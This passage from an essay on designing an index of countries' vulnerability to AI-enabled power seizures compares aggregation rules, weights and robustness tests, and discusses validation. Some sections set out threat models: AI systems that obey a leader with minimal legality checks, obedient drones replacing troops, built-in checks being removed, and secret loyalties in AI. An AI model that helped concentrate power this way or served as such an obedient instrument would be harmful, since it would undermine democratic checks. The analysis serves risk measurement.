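A simplified index might have only two components, AI control concentration (v₁) and institutional weakness (v₂), each running from 0 (safest) to 1 (most vulnerable). The country with the powerful minister is lopsided, scoring 0.9 on v₁ and 0.1 on v₂. A balanced country scores 0.5 on both.

| Rule | Formula | Lopsided country | Balanced country | Political claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
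| Geometric mean of vulnerability | √(v₁ × v₂) | 0.30 | 0.50 | A seizure needs both weaknesses |
| Arithmetic mean | (v₁ + v₂) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Good institutions cancel bad AI control, point for point |
| Geometric mean of resilience | 1 − √((1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂)) | 0.70 | 0.50 | Safety needs both strengths |
| Maximum, or weakest link | the larger of v₁ and v₂ | 0.90 | 0.50 | One weakness is enough |
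| Veto threshold | "high" if either exceeds 0.8 | High | Not triggered | Past some point, nothing compensates |

The same data can therefore make the lopsided country look much safer than the balanced one or much more vulnerable.

The two geometric means differ because a geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean and leans towards the lowest number in it. One good component therefore makes a country look less vulnerable in a vulnerability score, where low numbers are good, while one bad component makes it look less resilient in a resilience score, where low numbers are bad. The geometric mean of vulnerability scores suits cases where someone seizing power must overcome every safeguard, so that any one of them can stop the attempt. The maximum suits cases where getting past any one safeguard is enough.

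All three kinds of mean belong to one family, as da Silva Vieira and co-authors explain in a review of aggregation methods for wellbeing indices. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, give the formula as

*score = (Σ wᵢ × xᵢᵖ / Σ wᵢ)^(1/p)*

where the x's are component scores and the w's their weights. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it grow without limit gives the maximum. With p = 2 the lopsided country would score 0.64, and with p = 5 it would score 0.78. Builders who can't decide how far to allow compensation could publish results for several values of p.

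The aggregation rule also changes what the weights mean. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*, note that weights are trade-offs under rules that allow compensation and measures of relative importance under rules that don't. If an expert gives institutions 60 points and AI control 30, a weighted average treats one point of better institutions as making up for two points of worse AI control, though she may have meant only that institutions matter more.

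The choice of rule for combining indicators matters most for countries with lopsided scores. Da Silva Vieira and co-authors tried 13 methods on ten invented countries. One country, which had a high income but scored zero on both environmental measures, came eighth by arithmetic mean and ninth by geometric mean, and a veto rule excluded it. Principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to whatever varies most, put it first. Three countries with more balanced scores moved by no more than two places. In a power-seizure index, the countries with lopsided scores may be rich democracies where a few people control a lot of AI, and existing democracy scores are least informative for them.

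### If–then rules

Builders could also replace the formula with explicit rules. Corrente and colleagues use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness after brain injuries, to illustrate the problem. Doctors add up marks for eye opening, speech and movement, so a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on another. In the invented examples, one patient opens his eyes spontaneously but moves abnormally, while another opens hers only in response to pain but can hold a confused conversation. Both score 10 and count as moderate cases, but doctors can't tell why from the total alone.

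Their alternative starts with examples that experts have already classified. An algorithm then finds if–then rules that account for the classifications. In an example with 21 invented patients, it found 17 rules, seven of which were enough to cover every patient. A rule for power seizures might classify a country as at least highly vulnerable if one person can direct more than 10% of the autonomous weapons and no court can see the system's instructions.

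Experts could classify imaginary countries for this purpose, much as they could estimate the odds of a takeover in them. The method works even when some data are missing, and a government could see which conditions put it in a category. But the rule would apply to a country at 10.1% and not to one at 9.9%, so the index's designers would need to justify every threshold.

### How a disaster index combines its parts

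Disaster researchers faced a similar problem earlier. INFORM, a risk index run by the European Commission with United Nations and humanitarian partners, covers 191 countries. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* gives its main formula as

*risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × vulnerability^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)*

"Vulnerability" here means how easily a disaster would harm the population, which is only one part of the risk. Institutional strength belongs to the third term, lack of coping capacity. The risk is zero if any term is zero, which makes sense for disasters because a cyclone over an uninhabited sea causes no humanitarian crisis. Good institutions can also offset a serious hazard. In the 2024 edition, the United States rated high on hazard, low on vulnerability and very low on lack of coping capacity, and its overall risk was medium.

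INFORM combines hazards with coping capacity in one way and the indicators within them in the opposite way. The *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) explains that the developers reverse indicator scores, take their geometric mean, and then reverse the result, which makes the worst values count for more.

The reversal creates a problem because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. The developers avoid this by adding a constant equal to 10% of the scale. The auditors recommended 1%, because the larger constant shrinks the differences between the countries most at risk. For example, a country with the worst possible score on one of two components and the best on the other would have a vulnerability score of 1, the maximum, under the geometric mean of resilience. If the developers add 0.1 to each resilience score before taking the mean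 and subtract it afterwards, the vulnerability score falls to 0.77. With 0.01, it is 0.91.

The choice made little difference to INFORM as a whole. The auditors ran 5,000 simulations with different constants, weights and ways of filling gaps, and only 17 of the 191 countries changed risk category. But they tested only geometric means, not an arithmetic mean or a maximum, so the result is weak evidence that the basic rule doesn't matter.

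### The CORDA pilot

The CORDA pilot did test a different rule, and its ranking changed. CORDA is a student group that also runs an eight-week fellowship on AI and democracy. Its pilot index scores countries on how exposed they are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. The team chose 27 countries for their geographical and political variety and organised the index around five "drivers":

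- **Economic inequality:** AI replaces workers, and governments come to rely on income from AI more than on taxes from a broad population.
- **Information environment:** synthetic content and targeted propaganda make it harder to know what is true.
- **Elite defection:** AI concentrates wealth and breaks up the usual relations among elites.
- **State capacity:** AI develops faster than governments can regulate it.
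- **Polarisation:** social media algorithms amplify outrage.

The team grouped 29 AI indicators and 88 democracy indicators under these drivers, scaled them by min–max and took a simple mean of the driver scores. They estimated data missing at random from neighbouring values.

A higher score means a country is safer. Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies. Polarisation was the weakest driver for every country in the top two-thirds of the ranking, but for almost none in the bottom third. It also varied least, with a spread of about 32 points against roughly 60 for each of the others. Economic inequality and state capacity lowered scores most in the bottom third.

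The ranking was almost always stable when the team changed how they filled gaps, scaled the data or set the weights. The exception was switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, which moved New Zealand from 10th to 19th because its polarisation score was weak compared with its others.

Suppose one country scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on polarisation, while another scores 68 on all five.

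| Rule | Uneven country | Even country |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70.0 | 68 |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | 65.8 | 68 |
| Geometric mean of vulnerability, reversed | 74.3 | 68 |

The uneven country ranks higher under the first rule but lower under the second. If the pilot had measured vulnerability instead of safety, a geometric mean would have favoured uneven countries, and New Zealand might have ranked higher.

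The team chose the arithmetic mean mainly for simplicity and acknowledge that rewarding balance would be just as defensible. Treating polarisation as a weakest link, which made New Zealand fall, seems too harsh. Polarisation may make a leader's party less willing to stop him, but it doesn't give him any means of taking control. It makes much more sense to treat one person's control of a country's armed drones as a weakest link. Builders should therefore decide separately for each component how far strengths elsewhere can offset a weakness in it.

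The pilot's simple mean fits poorly with one of the team's ideas. They included the democracy indicators so that, at a given level of AI capability, authoritarian states would get a heavier penalty than democracies. The mean does give authoritarian states lower scores, but a ten-point worsening on AI lowers Denmark's score as much as China's. The formula therefore can't represent the idea that the same AI is more dangerous in a dictatorship, though a product or a regime-specific threshold could.

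The team list several other gaps:

- The state capacity driver covers governments' ability to regulate AI, but not AI systems inside the executive that answer only to its head.
- The drivers leave out surveillance and loyalty screening, which AI could make easier.
- The index treats AI as a tool, which may not suit systems that pursue goals of their own.
- It ignores benefits such as fact-checking and better public administration.
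- It doesn't cover gradual changes that could weaken democracy without anyone intending it.

The pilot's most serious gap for measuring power seizures is its lack of an executive component. A country could replace its civil service with software that follows the president's orders and keep the same score, at least until its democracy indicators started to fall. The team plan to work on this. A separate project may also help. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $157,565 for an index of how AI enables power concentration under all types of government, including mature democracies, according to its *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025).

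### Why institutions might be enough

Courts, legislatures and a free press have stopped leaders who already commanded the army. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted within hours to end it, even though troops had entered the building. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. An index that ignored such institutions would miss much of what protects a country.

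Institutions can also act before AI becomes dangerous. A parliament can require that government AI serve no partisan interest, and a procurement office can refuse systems that put one person above the law. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that some are hard for one person to remove, such as usage terms enforced by the technology itself. The limits Anthropic placed on its models for the US Department of War were weaker because they existed only in a contract.

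AI could also strengthen checks on power. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. She thinks AI tools could also help large numbers of people coordinate, which might give the majority more power than it has had before. If courts, journalists and opposition parties gain as much from AI as the executive does, strong institutions could still constrain it.

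### Why they might not

But these checks depend on what people do. South Korea's Constitutional Court partly credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. If the president had sent obedient drones instead of troops, the Assembly might never have voted, even though the constitution and the country's score for legislative constraints the day before would have been the same.

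The institutions might also do their jobs and still fail to stop automation. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems that prioritize his directives, with minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure. The resignations help him by removing the officials most likely to refuse an illegal order.

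In Hadshar's version, citizens keep the vote, but small groups within the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete on handouts because nobody has a job, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment. No one could name a date when power was seized. An index that gave full credit for free elections would rate this country as well protected.

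A court that is strong on paper also counts for less if, as Hadshar fears, AI acts faster than judges can rule.

These arguments depend on AI doing far more government work than it does now. Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stopped improving at that point. AI has improved a lot since, but no government has automated most of its coercive work, so for now strong institutions probably offset much of the danger. Whether they continue to do so depends on how automation changes the checks on power. The comparison with disasters fails here because a disaster can damage institutions, while automation could also replace their staff with AI systems that obey the people those institutions are meant to restrain.

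### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the offset could fade. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated its terms from data:

*effective constraint = c × (1 − a) + k × a*

Here a is the share of government work that AI does, c is the strength of the checks that rely on people, and k is the strength of the checks built into the AI systems, such as refusing illegal orders or requiring several approvals. All three run from 0 to 1. The formula is a weighted average of c and k, and automation shifts the weight from c to k.

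| Country | 10% automated | 80% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions (c = 0.9), weak built-in checks (k = 0.2) | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Strong institutions (c = 0.9), strong built-in checks (k = 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Weak institutions (c = 0.4), weak built-in checks (k = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Weak institutions (c = 0.4), strong built-in checks (k = 0.8) | 0.44 | 0.72 |

In the first row, the constraint falls from 0.83 to 0.34 even though the courts, the parliament and the press are as good as before. With strong checks built into the AI, it falls only to 0.82.

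Institutions also explain less of the difference between countries as more government work is automated. With weak built-in checks, the country with strong institutions is ahead by 0.45 when 10% of government work is automated, but by only 0.10 at 80%. A democracy index could therefore be a good guide to vulnerability now but become a poor one later, even if its data are accurate.

The last row looks too hopeful. A leader who can ignore the courts can probably also order the removal of built-in checks, so k is unlikely to be much higher than c for long. Suppose instead that k is always a fixed fraction r of c. The model then becomes

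*effective constraint = c × (1 − a × (1 − r))*

which is a product, like INFORM's main formula. If r is 0.89, about the ratio in the second row, the country with weak institutions ends up at 0.36 when 80% of the work is automated, and not at 0.72. Strong institutions then matter even in an automated state, because they decide whether the AI has any checks at all. But they have to act before the systems are in use.

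High values of k would also be hard to achieve. Forethought points out that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether those instructions are legal. A system that protected against a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and a leader could use AI to write a convincing justification. Armies may reasonably hesitate to buy weapons that make such judgements.

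The tradeoff between perpetrators also affects k. Hadshar gives the example of audits for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to plan a coup but would also prevent a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to switch its systems off if a government tried to seize power with them. The index therefore can't use the same k for the leader in office and the heads of AI companies.

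The model's biggest weakness is that it averages over the whole government, while a plotter can choose which part to use. Suppose AI does 10% of the work, but that 10% includes enough armed drones to hold the capital. The formula gives 0.83. If the rest of the army stays out, as in Davidson's scenario, the only constraint on the plotter is k, which is 0.2. The weakest-link rule then applies, even at a low level of automation.

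### Letting compensation shrink with automation

The builders could reflect this by starting with an average and moving towards the maximum as machines take over the work that a seizure needs:

*score = (1 − s) × arithmetic mean + s × maximum*

where s is the share of coercive work, such as guarding buildings and detaining people, that AI can do without human assent. The lopsided country from the start of this section, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, would score 0.54 if s were 0.1 and 0.82 if s were 0.8. Da Silva Vieira and co-authors tested a similar mixture with the weights fixed at a half each, and they describe another index that allows less compensation where achievement is low.

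The main drawback is that s is one of the indicators with no ready-made data. Experts would have to estimate it, so the builders should publish the score for both a low and a high value of s. A score for military officers would also need a different second component from a score for the leader in office, because a good constitutional court does little to stop an officer who commands drones.

Institutions should lower a country's score for AI control only where they can act on the AI systems in question. For example, if a minister controls the police's AI software, an independent court should lower the score if it can see the software's instructions and order it to stop, but not if the software is secret and the minister can ignore the ruling. Coders could therefore ask, for each important system, which body outside the executive could halt it and how quickly.

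Some index builders avoid the question by not producing a single number. *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson, 2026) combines 155 indicators for 174 countries into separate scores for four attributes: representation, rights, rule of law and participation. Doing the same here would leave readers to decide whether good courts make up for concentrated control of AI, and many would just average the scores. Publishing the component scores beside a combined score would at least let readers who reject the rule for combining them see how much it changed the result.

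## A worked example and a test of its robustness

This example uses four invented countries to show how much a ranking can depend on its builders' choices. Each country is scored from 0 (safest) to 1 (most vulnerable) on four components.

| Country | AI control concentration | Weak constraints | Weak control of forces | Elite concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a democracy at the AI frontier | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
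| Q, a coup-prone state with little AI | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| R, a personalist autocracy that imports AI | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| S, a small stable democracy | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A real index should have a separate score for each type of perpetrator. This example has one score per country to keep the arithmetic short.

### Four rules and one unstable country

With equal weights, the calculations for P are

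*arithmetic mean = (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.35*

*geometric mean of vulnerability = (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 0.24*

*one minus the geometric mean of resilience = 1 − (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75)^(1/4) ≈ 0.51*

and the maximum is 0.90. The other countries' scores come from the same formulas.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Order, most vulnerable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.26 | R, Q, P, S |
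| Geometric mean of vulnerability | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.25 | R, Q, S, P |
| One minus geometric mean of resilience | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.27 | R, Q, P, S |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 | P and R tied, Q, S |

R, Q and S keep the same order under every rule, but P can be the safest of the four or tie for the most vulnerable, depending on the rule.

P moves so much because its components are so uneven. All four rules give the same score to a country whose components are equal, and the results diverge as the components spread out. The gap between the arithmetic and the geometric mean of vulnerability is roughly

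*gap ≈ variance of the components / (2 × their mean)*

which comes to 0.15 for P, 0.04 for R, 0.03 for Q and 0.01 for S. The approximation is crude for P, whose actual gap is 0.11, but it puts the countries in the right order. R is uneven too, with 0.30 on forces and 0.90 on elites. Its average is already the highest, though, so a change of rule moves its score without moving its place.

The choice of mean also changes real rankings. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights. South Korea came 5th by arithmetic mean and 16th by geometric mean. It had far more patents per person than the United States, but it scored 4.8 on the Internet indicator, compared with Finland's 200.

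### The weight on AI

P's place also depends on how much AI control counts. Suppose AI control has weight w and the other three components share the rest equally. The arithmetic means are then

*P = 0.167 + 0.733w*

*Q = 0.700 − 0.400w*

*R = 0.683 − 0.083w*

*S = 0.233 + 0.117w*

P is the safest country until w reaches about 0.11, when it becomes more vulnerable than S. It becomes more vulnerable than Q at about 0.47 and than R at about 0.63.

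Experts could easily disagree by that much. The earlier panel of eight AI researchers and four coup scholars gave AI control about 47 points out of 100 on average, which gives P and Q nearly equal scores of 0.509 and 0.513. If another AI researcher replaced one of the coup scholars, the average would be 50 and P would rank as more vulnerable than Q.

### Varying every choice at once

Testing one choice at a time misses the effects of combinations. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed two tools to address this. Uncertainty analysis varies all the choices together and measures how much the results change. Sensitivity analysis works out how much of that change comes from each choice.

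In the version of this test that Nardo and colleagues describe, the builders list every debatable choice, such as the weights, the aggregation rule and the indicators to include, and give each alternative a probability. In each run, they randomly pick one alternative for every choice and compute a ranking. After thousands of runs, they report a range of ranks for each country, usually leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end. To vary the weights, they pick one expert at random and use all of that expert's weights, so that every run uses a combination someone would defend.

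The same simulation can include uncertain data. For example, if P's army won't say who controls its drones, P's AI score might lie between 0.50 and 0.95. P's arithmetic mean would then range from 0.25 to 0.36, and at the lower end P would look safer than S.

The four-country example is small enough to try every combination. Four rules and three AI weights make 12 rankings, in which P's rank (1 = most vulnerable) is:

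| Rule | AI weight 0.20 | AI weight 0.40 | AI weight 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Geometric mean of vulnerability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| One minus geometric mean of resilience | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1.5 (tied) | 1.5 (tied) | 1.5 (tied) |

P's ranks run from 1 to 4, R's from 1 to 2, Q's from 2 to 3 and S's from 3 to 4.

### Finding the choice that matters

The variance of P's rank over the 12 runs is 0.73. A variance-based sensitivity index gives the share of it that comes from one choice:

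*sensitivity index = V[E(rank | choice)] / V(rank)*

The formula that measured an indicator's influence on an index can also measure the influence of a decision by the builders. P's average rank is 2.67 under the arithmetic mean, 3 under the geometric mean of vulnerability, 2 under the resilience version and 1.5 under the maximum. The variance of those four averages is 0.34, so the choice of aggregation rule accounts for 47% of the total variance in P's rank. P's average ranks for the three AI weights are 2.88, 2.38 and 1.63, and the choice of weight accounts for 36%.

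The remaining 17% is interaction, because the effect of the weight depends on the rule. Changing the weight does nothing under the maximum but moves P two places under the geometric mean of vulnerability. A choice's total effect, which is its own share plus all its interactions, is 64% for the rule and 53% for the weight.

Settling the argument about the rule would reduce the uncertainty about P by 47% on average, more than settling any other single argument would.

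However, the answer depends on which alternatives the builders include. If they leave out the maximum, the rule's share in the example falls to 25% and the weight's rises to 68%. Builders who wanted to blame the experts for an unstable ranking could do so by testing only similar rules.

Bouka and Moulaye Ismail ran 1,000 simulations of their maritime index and traced 83% of the uncertainty in ranks to the weights, 16% to errors in the data and less than 1% to normalisation. They used an arithmetic mean in every run, so they didn't test whether the aggregation rule matters. Across the 185 countries, the 95% interval for a country's rank was 12 places wide on average. Singapore, which is as uneven as P because it has excellent shipping connections but only one port, ranked 43rd, give or take 15 places.

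Nardo and colleagues varied the rule for combining indicators, trying an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and a method that doesn't let a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another. They also varied the weights, experts, scales and sets of indicators. On average, a country moved almost three places in a ranking of 23. The combining rule alone explained about 25% of the variance, more than any other single choice, and interactions between choices explained half. They wrote that if builders disagree about the rule, "there is not much hope that a robust index will emerge". When they assumed that everyone had accepted the arithmetic mean, the ranking became fairly stable, and most of the remaining uncertainty came from the weights and the choice of expert.

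The choice of normalisation method made little difference in either study. A power-seizure index shouldn't rely on that result, because neither simulation included a switch between raw and logarithmic scales, and that choice matters a great deal for computing capacity.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a recent example of a country-level index. The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The index covers 135 countries and measures how well they govern AI, so a high score is good. It does not measure how easily someone could seize power in them.

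*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives government policy on AI 60% of the weight, the work of civil society groups 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30%. These weights follow the logic of the first edition, for which the project's core team divided up 100 points.

One existing index takes an arithmetic mean but adds a penalty that good scores elsewhere can't fully offset. A government loses 4% of its score for one documented use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk, such as biometric surveillance or social scoring, and 10% for four or more. A similar penalty could suit a power-seizure index, but 10% would be too small for a country where one person controls the armed drones. The penalty also depends on public evidence, so a secretive government may escape it.

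The robustness test used an adapted version of a spreadsheet tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to produce 47 alternative rankings. Combining seven ways of normalising the data, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean gave 42 of them. The other five came from methods that compare countries' positions and ignore the size of the gaps between them.

With linear normalisation and arithmetic means only, 44 countries moved five places or fewer and 88 moved ten or fewer. The other 47 moved more than ten places even though these methods stayed the same. The top and bottom of the ranking were the most stable.

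The geometric mean moved ranks the most, especially when the testers combined it with equal weights. Many countries score zero on several indicators, so the testers added a constant to the component scores, as INFORM's developers do, but a much larger one: 50 on a scale of 100. For a country with scores of 0 and 100 on two equally weighted components, that gives

*√(50 × 150) − 50 ≈ 36.6*

compared with 50 for the arithmetic mean and 0 for an ordinary geometric mean. Even this mild version disturbed the ranking more than any other choice except one of the position-based methods, which had a similar effect.

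Adeleke and colleagues based their published intervals on 15 models with linear normalisation and arithmetic means, leaving out the geometric means. They also dropped each country's highest and lowest rank.

| Country | Rank | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Portugal | 18 | 16–22 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

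The alternatives could raise China by only two places but lower it by 30. One likely reason is that equal weighting more than triples the weight of civil society, where China is probably weak. South Africa's published rank, by contrast, is close to the worst in its interval.

Adeleke and colleagues leave out the geometric means because this makes the intervals easier to interpret and consistent with their chosen method. They also argue that letting strong scores offset weak ones makes sense in a young field where most countries have gaps. Their intervals therefore give a fair picture of the uncertainty for readers who accept averaging, but are too narrow for those who don't. Since the aggregation rule is the main dispute in a power-seizure index, its builders should publish two intervals, one for their chosen rule and one for all the rules they tested.

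Even if an index publishes rank intervals, they may not reach the public. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* (2026) put the exact rank in its headline, although the interval was 45 to 50. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reported Nigeria as 38th, although the country's interval was 36 to 46.

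### Bands or ranks

The manual for *COIN Tool*, the Joint Research Centre's spreadsheet (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), recommends judging the robustness of each conclusion drawn from an index, not of the index as a whole. An index that measures one thing is usually more stable than one that measures several, but that doesn't make it better.

If the builders dropped the AI component, P would have the lowest score on every remaining component. It would then rank as the safest of the invented countries under all four rules, whatever the weights. That ranking would be perfectly robust, even though the index would no longer include the one component that makes P dangerous.

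A high correlation across the whole ranking can also hide a large change in the rank of a country that matters. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a rank correlation of 0.982 between its arithmetic and geometric versions. In the CORDA pilot, New Zealand fell nine places. If the nine countries it dropped behind each rose one place and nothing else changed, the correlation would still be 0.97.

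Checking pairs of countries is more useful than comparing their published rank intervals. R is worse than S on all four components, so no choice of weights or rule can put S above it. R also ranks above Q, and Q above S, in all 12 runs. The intervals don't show that R always ranks above Q, because R's ranks run from 1 to 2 and Q's from 2 to 3, so they overlap at 2. The same choices that push R down also push Q down. P ranks above Q in seven runs and below it in five, so there is no basis for saying which is more vulnerable.

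Grouping countries into tiers is one way to avoid false precision. The Sentience Readiness Index does this and treats the order within a tier as only a rough guide. Moving its largest weights by five percentage points changed the tier of at most two countries.

But bands with fixed limits have the same problem at those limits. Suppose the bands split the scale into thirds. Under the arithmetic mean, R scores 0.6625, which is 0.004 short of the high band, so it falls in the medium band with P, which scores 0.35. Under the maximum, P, Q and R are all high and even S is medium.

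A better method is to put two countries in different bands only if one ranks above the other in nearly all the runs, say 90%. The threshold is still arbitrary, but a tiny change in a score no longer moves a country to another band unless it changes many of the comparisons. The builders should keep publishing the scores, because a country can become much more vulnerable without leaving its band.

In the example, this puts R in the high band, Q in the medium band and S in the low band. P ranks above S in 11 of the 12 runs, but the runs don't reliably separate it from Q or R. The builders should therefore publish P as "medium to high" and explain that its band depends on whether its courts and parliament could stop the people who control its AI.

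## Testing an index when the event has never happened

A ranking can be robust to every change of weights and formula and still be wrong. Comparing its scores with later events would test it, but that would mean waiting for AI-enabled power seizures.

### Why waiting does not help

Suppose each country has a 0.1% chance of an AI-enabled power seizure each year. With 170 countries, the expected number over ten years is

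*170 × 0.001 × 10 = 1.7*

and there is an 18% chance that none happens at all. Collecting 20 cases, still a small sample, would take almost 120 years.

A decade without a seizure would not count against the index either. If the 34 most vulnerable countries carried 80% of the risk, each would have a 0.4% chance of a seizure per year and a 96% chance of getting through ten years without one, so even a good index would give most of its worst scores to countries that had no seizure. One seizure among those 34 countries would be only weak evidence for the index, since a random ranking would have a one in five chance of including that country in its top 34.

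The 0.1% figure is a guess, and the true chance may be much higher if AI keeps improving quickly. Evidence for testing the index would then arrive faster, but it would come from countries where a seizure had already happened, too late to help them.

An index is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence of this, most of which don't require the event itself:

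| Kind of validity | Question | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the indicators cover every part of the concept? | Experts, and a list of ways a seizure could happen |
| Convergent | Does the index agree with other measures of the same thing? | Another measure |
| Robustness | Do the results hold under other design choices? | The index's own data |
| Construct | Do the scores fit outcomes that should follow if the theory is right? | Related events, such as coups |
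| Predictive | Do scores given beforehand match what happens later? | Seizures, or attempts at them |

### The Global Health Security Index

Covid-19 provided a predictive test of one index of readiness for a rare disaster within months of the index's release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, at about the time the virus began to spread. The index used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

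The Global Health Security index did badly in an early test against COVID-19 deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared its scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries rated as better prepared had, if anything, more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a rival measure that the World Health Organization uses, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths much better, with each extra percentage point associated with about 10% more deaths.

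The correlation between index scores and deaths per head later reversed. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed 20 European countries and found a correlation of +0.52 in July 2020, none at the end of that year, −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had some of the lowest death rates in the first summer and some of the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended because nobody has seriously attacked them yet.

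Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the early studies did not test the index fairly. Countries with good health systems count their deaths more completely, which makes their outcomes look worse. The studies also compared countries on a single date, although the pandemic came in waves. And the scores couldn't measure whether political leaders would use the capacity they had, or whether people would trust them. They cite a reanalysis by Ledesma and co-authors, which used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths over two years and found that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths.

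Most of these objections would apply to a power-seizure index. Countries with a free press would probably report more failed plots than secretive countries, and so could look more troubled than they are. Leadership and obedience would matter too, as they did when martial law failed in South Korea in 2024.

Stoto and colleagues also argue that preparedness scores are meant to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary but not sufficient", not to predict outcomes. This defence is less convincing for a power-seizure index, because a vulnerability score predicts how easily a seizure would succeed if someone tried. Builders who want only to point out gaps can publish a list of them without ranking countries.

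Even the favourable results may partly reflect national income. In Goldschmidt's data, the correlation with excess deaths was −0.69 for the index and −0.71 for income per head. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a similar problem in 59 countries. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, had a significant link with deaths in 2021. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, so it was not purely a test of scores given before the pandemic.

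The index's 140 questions may therefore have measured mainly how rich and well run a country was, which existing data already showed. A power-seizure index could likewise end up measuring mainly how democratic a country is. Its builders should always test it against a simple measure, such as V-Dem's liberal democracy score or income per head, because doing better than chance is too easy a test.

### What to learn from Hurricane Sandy

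Disaster researchers have tested vulnerability scores in a way that fits the power-seizure problem better. In *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019) studied only the neighbourhoods in New York and New Jersey that Hurricane Sandy flooded in October 2012, and they controlled for water depth. This let them separate how vulnerable people were from how severely they were flooded. A test of vulnerability to power seizures should likewise include only countries where someone attempted one, and control for the strength of the attempt.

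One study tested four ways of scoring social vulnerability against four outcomes: applications for federal aid, renters who lost belongings, damaged homes and property losses. Three of the methods gave each neighbourhood a single score. These were the Social Vulnerability Index from the University of South Carolina, an index of the same name from the US Centers for Disease Control, and a version with expert weights.

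The three indices correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.75 and rated much the same places as vulnerable. But the only significant simple correlation between any index and any outcome had the wrong sign. After allowing for flood depth and for similarities between neighbouring areas, the expert-weighted index predicted three of the four outcomes and the South Carolina index predicted two. The Centers for Disease Control index, which officials use to plan for disasters, predicted none, and three of its relationships had the wrong sign.

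The same indicator can mean different things in different places. Renting and having no car are usually signs of hardship, but in Manhattan they often mean that someone lives in an expensive area with good public transport. The indicators of AI control have the same problem. If only three people can change a police force's software, that could reflect careful security or a minister who has shut everyone else out.

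The fourth method, which sorted neighbourhoods into five types, did best. Outcomes differed significantly between the types on all four measures, and neighbourhoods with many elderly people and nursing homes most consistently had the worst outcomes. This is one storm in one region, and Rufat and colleagues found little consistency across eleven earlier studies, but it is a reason to publish country types beside the scores. For example, "strong courts, concentrated AI" describes the invented country P from the worked example much better than its score of 0.35 does.

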